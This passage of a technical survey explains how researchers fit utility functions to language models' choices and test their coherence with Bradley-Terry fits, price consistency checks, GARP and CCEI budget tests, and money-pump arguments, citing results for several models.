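so a utility gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, and the three options above could have scores of 1347, 1174 and 1000. The traditional Elo system also updates the scores after every game, moving more points when the result is a surprise. That makes the final scores depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

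### Fitting a cycle

Suppose an agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The three utility gaps, u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A), add up to zero, so raising one means lowering at least one other. The lowering always reduces the likelihood by more than the raising increases it. The best fit therefore gives all three options equal utility, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

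An agent that flips a coin for every choice gets the same utilities as the cyclic agent. The two can be distinguished only by comparing the predictions with the data, since the coin-flipper's choices match the predicted probability of 0.5 and the cyclic agent's choices differ from it as much as possible. No score computed from the fitted utilities alone can show this difference. For example, the "decisiveness" score in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* is the average distance of the predicted probabilities from 0.5, which would be zero for both agents. It is therefore still worth counting cycles separately.

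The size of the gap between two utilities can be estimated only from how often the agent goes against its own ranking. If an agent always picks a over b, b over c, and a over c, the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps widen, so the best-fitting utilities grow without limit. Software prevents this by penalizing large values, but then the size of each gap depends on the penalty.

### The Thurstonian model

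Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws for x and y are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and a variance of ½ for every option, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.98.

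The Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models behave much alike when all the variances are equal. With a separate variance for each outcome, the Thurstonian model can also represent an agent that chooses erratically when a particular outcome is involved. It still can't represent a cycle, because the option with the higher mean always has a probability above one half of being chosen. The majority choices it predicts are therefore transitive regardless of the data.

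### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues applied this procedure to 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, ranging from very small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, looked more coherent in several ways.

Larger models were more decisive, and their answers changed less when experimenters presented the same comparison differently. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, although a forced choice can only show how firmly a model answers. Cycles also became rarer with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips. The accuracy of the fitted utilities on test choices rose steadily with scale.

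Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to produce each outcome's mean and variance from the activations that arise when the model reads that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as freely fitted utilities did, so information about an outcome's rank is present before any comparison. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses, since a probe could also be picking up how desirable people generally consider the outcome.

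Later work has confirmed that a single utility function can predict most of a model's forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* replicated the result with 94.4% held-out accuracy. The claim that larger models are more coherent has held up less well. Ajayi and colleagues found GPT-5.4 Mini more consistent than GPT-5.4 on their ladders of outcomes. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did about as well without reasoning (60.0%) as GPT-5.4 did with it (58.6%). They suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

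### Indifference under forced choice

Some models pick "A" regardless of which option is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between \$3,000 and a car, but it chose \$10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over \$1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a probability of 0.5, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices much better.

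One of the most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But GPT-4o's answers to such comparisons can change when it is allowed to state indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

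That result doesn't remove the bias. Developers train models to give even-handed answers to questions like this, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked outright. The bias could matter when an agent has to allocate a scarce resource, because it cannot always choose the midpoint. But the forced format makes a slight bias look like a considered ranking of human lives, and the fitted utilities don't distinguish the two.

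### What held-out accuracy hides

Held-out accuracy is evidence of coherence, because if an agent's choices followed no ordering, utilities estimated from one set of pairs would be useless for predicting another. But most lists of outcomes contain many easy pairs, such as curing a disease against being hit by an asteroid. Suppose 80% of the test pairs are easy and the utilities predict 99% of them correctly, while the other 20% are close calls and the utilities predict only 55% of those. Overall accuracy is then about 90%, even though the utilities do barely better than chance on the close calls.

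Accuracy also depends on how experimenters select pairs. Adaptive sampling favors near-ties, so test pairs drawn from an adaptive sample are harder to predict than pairs drawn at random. Accuracies from two studies are comparable only if both used the same outcomes and the same rule for choosing test pairs. Even within one study, a more decisive model has fewer near-ties, which by itself raises the accuracy of its fitted utility function. This may explain some of the improvement with scale in *Utility Engineering*.

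Accuracy also ignores how far off a predicted probability is. It would be 100% for the agent with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, because the fitted values of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82 are all on the correct side of one half. Scoring the probabilities themselves, for example by their average squared error, would reveal the misfit.

The ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues shows that a formula can predict a model's choices well even when those choices are inconsistent. They fitted a formula that used only the rung of the ladder and the identity of the fixed alternative, and tested it on held-out combinations. They measured its predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial on which the model picked the rung than to one on which it picked the alternative. The average AUC was 91.8%. It was still 66.4% when they shuffled the rung labels, because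 some alternatives are harder to beat. For the base version of GLM-4.5, the AUC was 79.4%, but only 10.1% of its results were monotonic. The formula can predict well from a general upward trend, even if neighbouring rungs are often in the wrong order.

### One noisy ordering or several

Fitting a single utility function means treating every departure from its ranking as noise, which can be a mistake. The university teacher in the previous section has a definite ranking of meeting places each day, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices gives all three the same utility and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

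*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single ordering, with the same noise on every item, can explain language models' choices. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a single ordering of this kind produced the choices, they would have to satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that an agent that favours a over b and b over c must favour a over c at least as strongly as in either of the first two comparisons. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and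 the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test doesn't quite rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*, because a Thurstonian model with uneven variances can also break the rule. Suppose a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8, 0 and 1. The model then predicts b over c 84% of the time but a over c only 75% of the time, because a's utility varies so much. But the model could not produce a genuine majority cycle like the one in the car dilemmas.

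Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. On each choice, the mixture first draws one of up to five sets of utilities, and then either chooses according to that set or, with some probability, flips a coin:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_k(x) - u_k(y))}}\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of the k-th set of utilities and $\alpha_k$ is its rate of coin flips. A mixture can fit the data better just because it has more parameters, so the models were fitted with every comparison of a fifth of the pairs held out at a time, then used to predict those comparisons. The mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single set of utilities in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

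Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that it absorbed from many authors. Their factual tasks suggest that some of the multiple orderings reflect errors rather than different values. Two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B rank Denver as the third-largest of the 50 American cities, while the dominant one ranks it 41st. A single ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B in every task except the jokes. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look the same as multiple orderings, and that they have no independent check on what the orderings mean.

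### Are the sizes of the gaps stable?

A fitted utility function gives the sizes of the gaps between options as well as their ranking, and researchers often use those sizes. Mazeika and colleagues tested them with lotteries. If utilities are cardinal, the utility of an even chance of \$100 or nothing should lie halfway between the utilities of \$100 and of nothing. The average error in such comparisons fell as models became more capable, which is some evidence that the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

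They also used the gaps to compute exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

to the utilities of different quantities $N$, and then worked out what quantity of one good has the same utility as a given quantity of another. The logarithm makes the answer fragile. If $a_X$ is 0.5, a shift of only 0.5 in the utility to be matched multiplies the required quantity by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or about 2.7. An error too small to change many places in the ranking can therefore more than double an exchange rate.

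*Utility Engineering* reports stability checks in which the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, misspellings and different option labels. The correlations were also strong when the question followed long extracts of unrelated software code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more relevant change by varying the task in which the choice arises. Five models compared 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

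The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the sizes of the utilities varied more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and took the ratio of the utilities of each pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread is inevitable when comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates, and ratios become erratic when a utility is close to zero. The changes in rank don't have this problem, and some are striking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, two in the video script, and none in the other three settings.

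### Item prices and swap prices

One way to check the size of a preference more directly is to infer prices from choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs and fitted a utility function with a weight for each feature and for the price. If a harbour view added 0.6 to a room's utility and every extra HK\$100 took away 0.2, the view would be worth HK\$300. (Yamin and colleagues similarly fitted cost functions to medical decisions.) The larger models' choices yielded interpretable prices. The smaller models often picked whichever room came first, and some of the fits implied that they preferred to pay more.

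Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked a model for the prices directly. They gave it a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and had it answer two kinds of question on the user's behalf. An *item question* asks for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. A *swap question* presents two offers with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

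The answers should agree. Suppose a model says the user would pay up to \$400 for flight x, listed at \$300, and up to \$480 for flight y, listed at \$350. Flight x is then worth \$100 more than its price and flight y \$130 more, so y could cost \$30 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers \$90 to the swap question, no pair of values for the flights fits all three answers. The closest fit values x at \$380 and y at \$500, and misses each answer by \$20.

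Ford and colleagues also checked swap answers against each other with the *path-sum check*, which requires the dollar amounts to add up. If y is better than x by \$10 and z is better than y by \$10, then z should be better than x by \$20. An agent that answers \$50 fails the check, but its ranking of z over y over x is still transitive, because transitivity depends only on which offer is better in each pair. Bradley-Terry utilities likewise require the logarithms of the odds to add up, which is why no utilities fitted the agent with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, even though its majority ranking was transitive.

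The main experiment used nine combinations of domain and user description, with 300 questions in total, and each model answered every question 15 times. All six models failed the joint test of whether a single set of dollar values fits each combination. Five failed in all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table gives the root-mean-square error left after fitting the best value for each item, in dollars and as a percentage of the average listed price. The last two columns give the share of individual comparisons with a statistically significant mismatch.

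| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path-sum mismatch | Item–swap mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$17 (4.6%) | \$38 (1.6%) | \$109 (19.9%) | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | \$8 (2.1%) | \$48 (2.0%) | \$104 (18.9%) | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | \$15 (4.0%) | \$52 (2.2%) | \$106 (19.2%) | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | \$11 (3.0%) | \$74 (3.2%) | \$128 (23.2%) | 39.6% | 64.6% |
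| Llama 3.3 70B | \$18 (4.9%) | \$142 (6.1%) | \$198 (36.0%) | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | \$18 (5.0%) | \$65 (2.8%) | \$247 (44.9%) | 6.2% | 41.7% |

An error of 2% to 5% on a flight may not matter to anyone, even if it is statistically significant. Qwen has the fewest significant mismatches but the largest errors on flights and hotels, probably because its answers varied more between calls, which makes a real mismatch harder to detect.

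Hotels look much worse than the other domains, but the comparison is unfair. For each user description, the flight fit had 19 adjustable values for 38 questions, while the hotel fit had only three for 23 and so could accommodate far less inconsistency in the choices. Hotel prices also ran from \$100 to \$1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues assume that an extra dollar always matters equally to the user, but a sensible person on a tight budget would violate that assumption over such a range.

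Small errors can also accumulate. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues split four comparisons into more and more steps, for example by lengthening a flight a little at a time. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. All six models had larger gaps at eight and sixteen steps than at two, although four comparisons are too few to establish a general rule.

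People give inconsistent prices too, and without human answers to the same questions it is unclear whether the models are any worse. The more pressing problem for a designer is that the choice of question can change the decision. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the item prices clearly favoured one offer and the swap answer clearly favoured the other. In those cases, a booking agent built on one kind of question would buy a different ticket from an agent built on the other, for the same user and model.

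## Budget tests and the efficiency index

A pairwise choice compares two options, while a purchase compares one bundle of goods with everything else the same money could have bought. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods, priced at 2 and 1, and buys four units of the first and two of the second, written (4, 2). It could also have bought (5, 0), (3, 4) or (0, 10), or bought (2, 4) and kept 2. Its choice reveals that it likes (4, 2) at least as much as any other bundle it could have bought.

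Budgets can also separate preference from indifference, which a forced choice between two options can't do. The agent chose (4, 2) over (3, 4), which also costs 10, so it likes (4, 2) at least as much but may be indifferent between them. The bundle (2, 4) costs only 8. If more is always better, the agent strictly prefers (3, 4) to (2, 4), so it must also strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4).

Now the prices change to 1 and 2, and the agent buys (2, 4). This again costs 10, and (4, 2) would have cost 8. By the same argument, the agent now strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). It has contradicted itself in two purchases by buying more of whichever good was more expensive.

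### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$, $x_t$ for the bundle the agent bought, and $p_t \cdot x$ for the cost of a bundle $x$ at those prices. Economists use the following terms:

- $x_t$ is *directly revealed preferred* to $x_s$ if the agent could have afforded $x_s$ when it bought $x_t$, that is, if $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. The preference is strict if $x_s$ would have cost less.
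- $x_t$ is *indirectly revealed preferred* to $x_s$ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other, for example from $x_t$ to $x_r$ and from $x_r$ to $x_s$.

GARP requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or indirectly, then $x_s$ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to $x_t$, which means $p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$. GARP allows cycles made up entirely of exact ties, because the agent may be indifferent between those bundles.

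In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. It is easy to show that purchases explained by a utility function satisfy GARP. If the agent always buys the best bundle it can afford, utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, so the chain can't end at a bundle the agent strictly prefers to the first one.

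The other direction takes more work, because it has to produce a utility function from nothing but prices and purchases. The trick is to find two numbers for each purchase, a utility $u_t$ and a positive value of money $\lambda_t$, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The right-hand side caps the utility of $x_s$. It starts from the utility of $x_t$ and goes up or down according to how much more or less $x_s$ would have cost than $x_t$ at the prices of purchase $t$.

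*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) finds the numbers by adding one purchase at a time. If GARP holds, and leaving exact ties aside, there must be a purchase at which the agent could not afford any of the other bundles. Otherwise one could start at any purchase, move to a bundle the agent could have bought instead, and keep going until the path came back on itself, which would be a cycle. Set that purchase aside and find numbers for the rest. Then put it back, with a utility low enough to fit under all the other caps. Every other bundle costs more at its prices, so a large enough $\lambda$ lifts its own cap above all their utilities. (Ties need more care. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) handles them by ranking all the purchases first and then building the numbers up in that order.)

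The utility of any bundle, bought or not, can now be the lowest of its caps:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \right].$$

This utility function assigns the value $u_t$ to each purchased bundle $x_t$. Any other bundle the agent could have afforded at purchase $t$ costs no more than $x_t$, so the cap from purchase $t$ limits its utility to at most $u_t$. By this measure, the agent bought the best bundle it could afford every time.

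For the agent that bought (4, 2) and then (2, 4), the inequalities are $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no values satisfy both inequalities.

### The critical cost efficiency index

GARP is pass or fail, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it. The CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973, measures how badly an agent fails. It shrinks every budget by a factor $e$ and counts a comparison only if the agent could have afforded the other bundle with the reduced amount. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of the values of $e$ that work.)

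In the example, the agent spent 10 each time and the other bundle would have cost 8. At $e = 0.9$ the budgets shrink to 9, and the other bundle is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At $e = 0.8$ the budgets shrink to 8, exactly the cost of the other bundle. The two strict preferences become ties, which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.8.

A CCEI of 0.8 means that, whatever utility function the agent has, there is at least one purchase where it could have done as well for about 20% less (Polisson and Quah, 2024, *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*). In the example, if the agent likes (4, 2) at least as much as (2, 4), it overpaid in the second round, and if it likes (2, 4) more, it overpaid in the first. The index doesn't show that it overpaid in both, so it is less exact to say, as people often do, that the agent wasted 20% of its money.

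A longer record can contain many cycles. Removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle, so the comparison that is easiest to remove sets the cycle's score. The CCEI is the lowest score of any cycle, so it ignores how many there are. An agent that makes one big mistake in 25 purchases may score 0.8, while an agent that constantly makes small mistakes scores 0.95. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), Federico Echenique objects to the "wasted income" reading and shows that an agent with less stable preferences can get the higher score. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, but their reading concerns the size of an agent's errors and doesn't answer the objection about stability.

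The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent buys (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1 as before, but at prices 1 and 2 it buys (3, 4), which costs 11. In the first round (3, 4) would have cost exactly 10, so the agent revealed that it likes (4, 2) at least as much. In the second round (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so the agent revealed a strict preference for (3, 4). Together these choices violate GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, the agent can no longer afford (3, 4) in the first round, which removes the cycle, so the CCEI is 1.

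In effect, the index reflects the more charitable explanation, that the agent likes (3, 4) very slightly better and its first purchase was a negligible mistake. The less charitable explanation is that it paid 11 for a bundle no better than one that cost 8. Such cases made up the majority of all violations in three of the four studies that Murphy and Banerjee (2014) reviewed in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*. An experimenter can avoid exact ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, though rounding the prices can bring the ties back.

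### When random choices pass

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would have earned it. An agent that spends its whole budget each round can violate GARP only if some of the budget lines cross. For example, if prices stay the same and the budget rises from 10 to 20, the agent can't violate GARP, because the bundle it buys in the second round was unaffordable in the first.

Even budgets that cross may be a weak test of consistency. In the first example, only a third of each budget line lies inside the other budget. An agent that picks a random point on each line violates GARP only if both points fall in those thirds, which happens one time in nine, so it passes 89% of the time.

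The standard remedy is to simulate many random choosers and see how often they fail the test. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 turned it into a measure of a test's power. Power varies enormously between tests. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices pass one partial check about 43% of the time and one of the full tests about once in ten million tries.

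Beating a random chooser is still a weak test of consistency, since few real agents spread their choices evenly along a budget line. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller used a tougher comparison, drawing each simulated choice from the choices that real subjects made on the same budget. The simulated subjects then make typical choices, but each choice is drawn independently of the others.

### GPT-3.5 as a shopper

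*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first budget test of a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

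With the standard wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each of the four versions had no violations, and the model's average CCEI was higher than people's in every version. The test had plenty of power, as 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to the scores, although the model gave more invalid answers at 1, which the analysis excluded.

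Chen and colleagues then changed how they presented the choices. In one variation, they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", without changing the budgets. In another, the model picked from a list of 11 points on the budget line. The table gives the average CCEI.

| Goods | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
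| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell, but by less. With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 almost always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. With the reworded prices, this pattern nearly disappeared in choices between risky assets and between money now and money later. When the model divided money between itself and a stranger, it tended to give more to whichever side was more expensive. The model may have misread which good was cheaper.

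Chen and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar format led the model to give stock answers, such as an equal split when the prices were reworded and the first or last option when it chose from a list. But neither habit would lower the score if the model stuck to it. An agent that always spends half its money on each good passes GARP at any prices, because it acts as if it were maximizing the product of the two quantities. An agent that always spends everything on the first good also passes. The model must therefore have scored low because it switched between habits or applied one of them inconsistently.

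The high scores have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the standard choices, estimating the weight the agent puts on one good against the other and how readily it shifts spending to the cheaper good. For people, both estimates varied a good deal with the goods. People put a weight of 0.735 on their own money and 0.265 on the stranger's, for example. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four versions, and the estimate for shifting spending was between 0.46 and 0.53. The model divided its points between meat and tomatoes much as it divided money between itself and a stranger. A rule such as "buy more of whatever is cheaper" would explain all of these results without any preference about the goods.

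The test was also easier to pass than it looks, because it used only two goods. As Chen and colleagues note, with two goods, checking pairs of purchases is equivalent to checking longer chains. Their experiment therefore couldn't detect an agent whose choices are consistent on every pair of purchases but form a cycle over three or more, which can happen once there are three goods.

Four other models also scored well in the standard setting, with averages between 0.953 and 1.000 in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025). But passing GARP doesn't require sophisticated cognition. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm chose its food as if it were maximizing utility, and points out that this kind of rationality neither presupposes nor establishes reasoning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026)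 recommends using the tests to diagnose a trained language model, but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function, because the results depend on the prompt, the model version and the domain. For example, GPT-3.5 lost its near-perfect scores when the prices were reworded.

### Budgets for moral answers

A budget test needs prices, which moral opinions don't have. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, addressed this by imposing trade-offs between answers. In October 2024 he asked 39 models to rate, from 0 to 5, their agreement with five statements. The statements were about withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent, putting a few people at risk to save many, and restricting autonomy for the good of society.

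After one round in which any answers were allowed, each model faced 160 rounds with a constraint. In one, twice the first answer plus the sum of the other four had to equal 12, so a model could agree more with the first statement only by agreeing less with others. Unlike having more goods in a shop, a higher rating isn't better than a lower one, so Seror also applied the constraint with the scale reversed for every combination of statements. In some rounds, a model therefore had to trade agreement with one statement against disagreement with another.

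In each round, the model chose from a list of 100 sets of answers. But 521 sets satisfy each constraint, and the GARP check treats all of them as available, so a perfectly coherent model could appear to contradict itself because the set it preferred wasn't on the list. To account for this, Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers that faced the same lists.

Seven models beat at least 95% of their random choosers, and two of them, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, beat 99%. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 95% level, so some of the consistency is probably real. But 30 of the 39 did not beat even 90% of their random choosers. The raw scores are hard to interpret, since the seven models that passed scored only between 0.33 and 0.42. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o both scored 0.333, yet Llama passed and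 GPT-4o beat only about 70% of its random choosers. Testing a simulated agent with a fixed utility function on the same lists would show how high a coherent model could score.

Seror also estimated the answers each of the seven models would ideally give. The estimates were close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.06, but I am cautious about reading this as moderation.

 The constraints are symmetrical around the middle of the scale, so the estimates for a random chooser would also tend to land near 2.5.

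### GARP as a training signal

*Revealed Rationality*, a 2026 paper by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes using GARP to evaluate language models because, unlike most evaluations, it doesn't need someone to specify the right answer. A developer generates budget problems, has the model divide the money, and computes the CCEI of its choices. The shortfall, 1 − CCEI, can serve as a test score or as a penalty to reduce in training. It suits training because, for given prices, it changes smoothly as the model's choices change. Measures of how much money an adversary could extract from the agent avoid the edge case in which the CCEI is 1 although GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in a choice.

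Afriat's theorem gives the GARP check an advantage over a list of separate consistency tests. If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function explains them all, so no further test of the same purchases could show them to be inconsistent with utility maximization. New purchases could still reveal an inconsistency, and *Revealed Rationality* suggests having a second model look for budget problems on which the first is likely to fail. It also recommends using more goods and more budgets than Chen and colleagues did, because a language model can answer thousands of questions, which would exhaust a human subject.

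Andrews advises fixing one role for each batch of questions. Suppose a model buys (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1 while playing a character who loves the first good, and (2, 4) at prices 1 and 2 while playing one who loves the second. Each character is consistent, but pooling their purchases gives a CCEI of 0.8. By contrast, if a model playing one character chooses differently when the same budget problem is reworded, any resulting violations count against the model.

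A model can bring the penalty to zero by spending half its money on each good, whatever role it is playing. Its choices would then be perfectly coherent but would ignore the role. Andrews proposes using the penalty alongside other training signals, one of which would have to reward adherence to the role.

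## When an apparent inconsistency is a real one

Every test so far counts a departure from a single ordering against the agent. Sometimes that is fair, but sometimes the agent had no preference to express or had a good reason to answer differently the second time. Knowing why a cycle would be a fault at all helps to tell these cases apart.

### The money pump, premise by premise

An apparent inconsistency is usually said to be real if it exposes the agent to a money pump. In 1955 Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey. An academic can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at \$5,000 (A), an associate professorship at \$5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at \$6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title costs him only \$500. But he prefers C to A, because \$1,000 is too much to give up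 for a title. He starts with A and pays the dean \$20 to swap it for C, another \$20 to swap C for B, and another \$20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and \$60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

Philosophers have attacked every premise of this argument, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends it against them. One premise is that the academic will pay for what he prefers. He could escape by refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson replies that a strict preference has some margin, so some fee is small enough. (If money came only in indivisible coins, the dean could charge a small chance of losing one.)

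Another premise is that the academic judges each swap on its own. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the academic could look ahead. If he knows about all three offers, he can see that he would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave him with A after paying three fees, and he prefers to stop at C.

Foresight protects the academic from that sequence of offers, but not from one that Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. The dean first asks for \$20 to let the academic keep A. If he refuses, the dean offers him B. If he refuses that, the dean offers him C, and if he refuses that too, he keeps A for free. The academic reasons backwards. He prefers C to A, so he would take C at the last step. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and he prefers A less \$20 to B, so he pays, even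 though he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

In 1990, Edward McClennen answered that the academic can plan to refuse everything and stick to the plan. This denies the premise that a choice should depend only on what is still available. At the last step, the academic would have to take A while preferring C, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If the plan instead changes his preferences so that he now prefers A to C, he has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what he should do according to the argument. This second objection is stronger than the first. David Gauthier held that keeping to a plan can be rational even when one would prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson answers that the plan no longer serves the agent's ends, but this is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the point of a plan is to keep to it.

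Gustafsson tried in 2013 to avoid these disputes with a version of the money-pump argument that does not depend on a sequence of trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to it.

Some of this matters less for language models than for people. A model that answers every question in a fresh context doesn't remember earlier trades and has no plan to stick to. Unless the prompt describes the whole sequence of offers, the model cannot use foresight or resolve, so a trader who knew its cycle of preferences could run the dean's original scheme. A stable cycle of strict preferences is therefore a practical liability in such a model, whatever one thinks about rationality in general.

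### Indifference and incomparability

The argument requires strict preferences, but an agent may prefer neither of two options. It may find them equally good, as with two identical coins. Or it may be unable to rank them, like the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country.

The *small-improvement test* separates indifference from incomparability when an agent prefers neither A nor B. It replaces A with a slightly better option, $A^+$, which the agent clearly prefers to A, and checks whether the agent also prefers $A^+$ to B. If the agent was indifferent between A and B, it must prefer $A^+$ to B. By transitivity, $A^+$ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as $A^+$, then A would be too, because A is at least as good as B, which contradicts the preference for $A^+$ over A. An extra £10 settles a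 choice between two equal coins, but it would not settle the young man's choice. If the agent still prefers neither option after the small improvement, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. Joseph Raz proposed a similar mark of incomparable value in the 1980s.

With a language model, the test has to use choice frequencies. Suppose a model picks A over B half the time and $A^+$ over A every time. $A^+$ should beat B almost every time if the model is indifferent between A and B, but may still win only about half the time if the model has a preferential gap between them.

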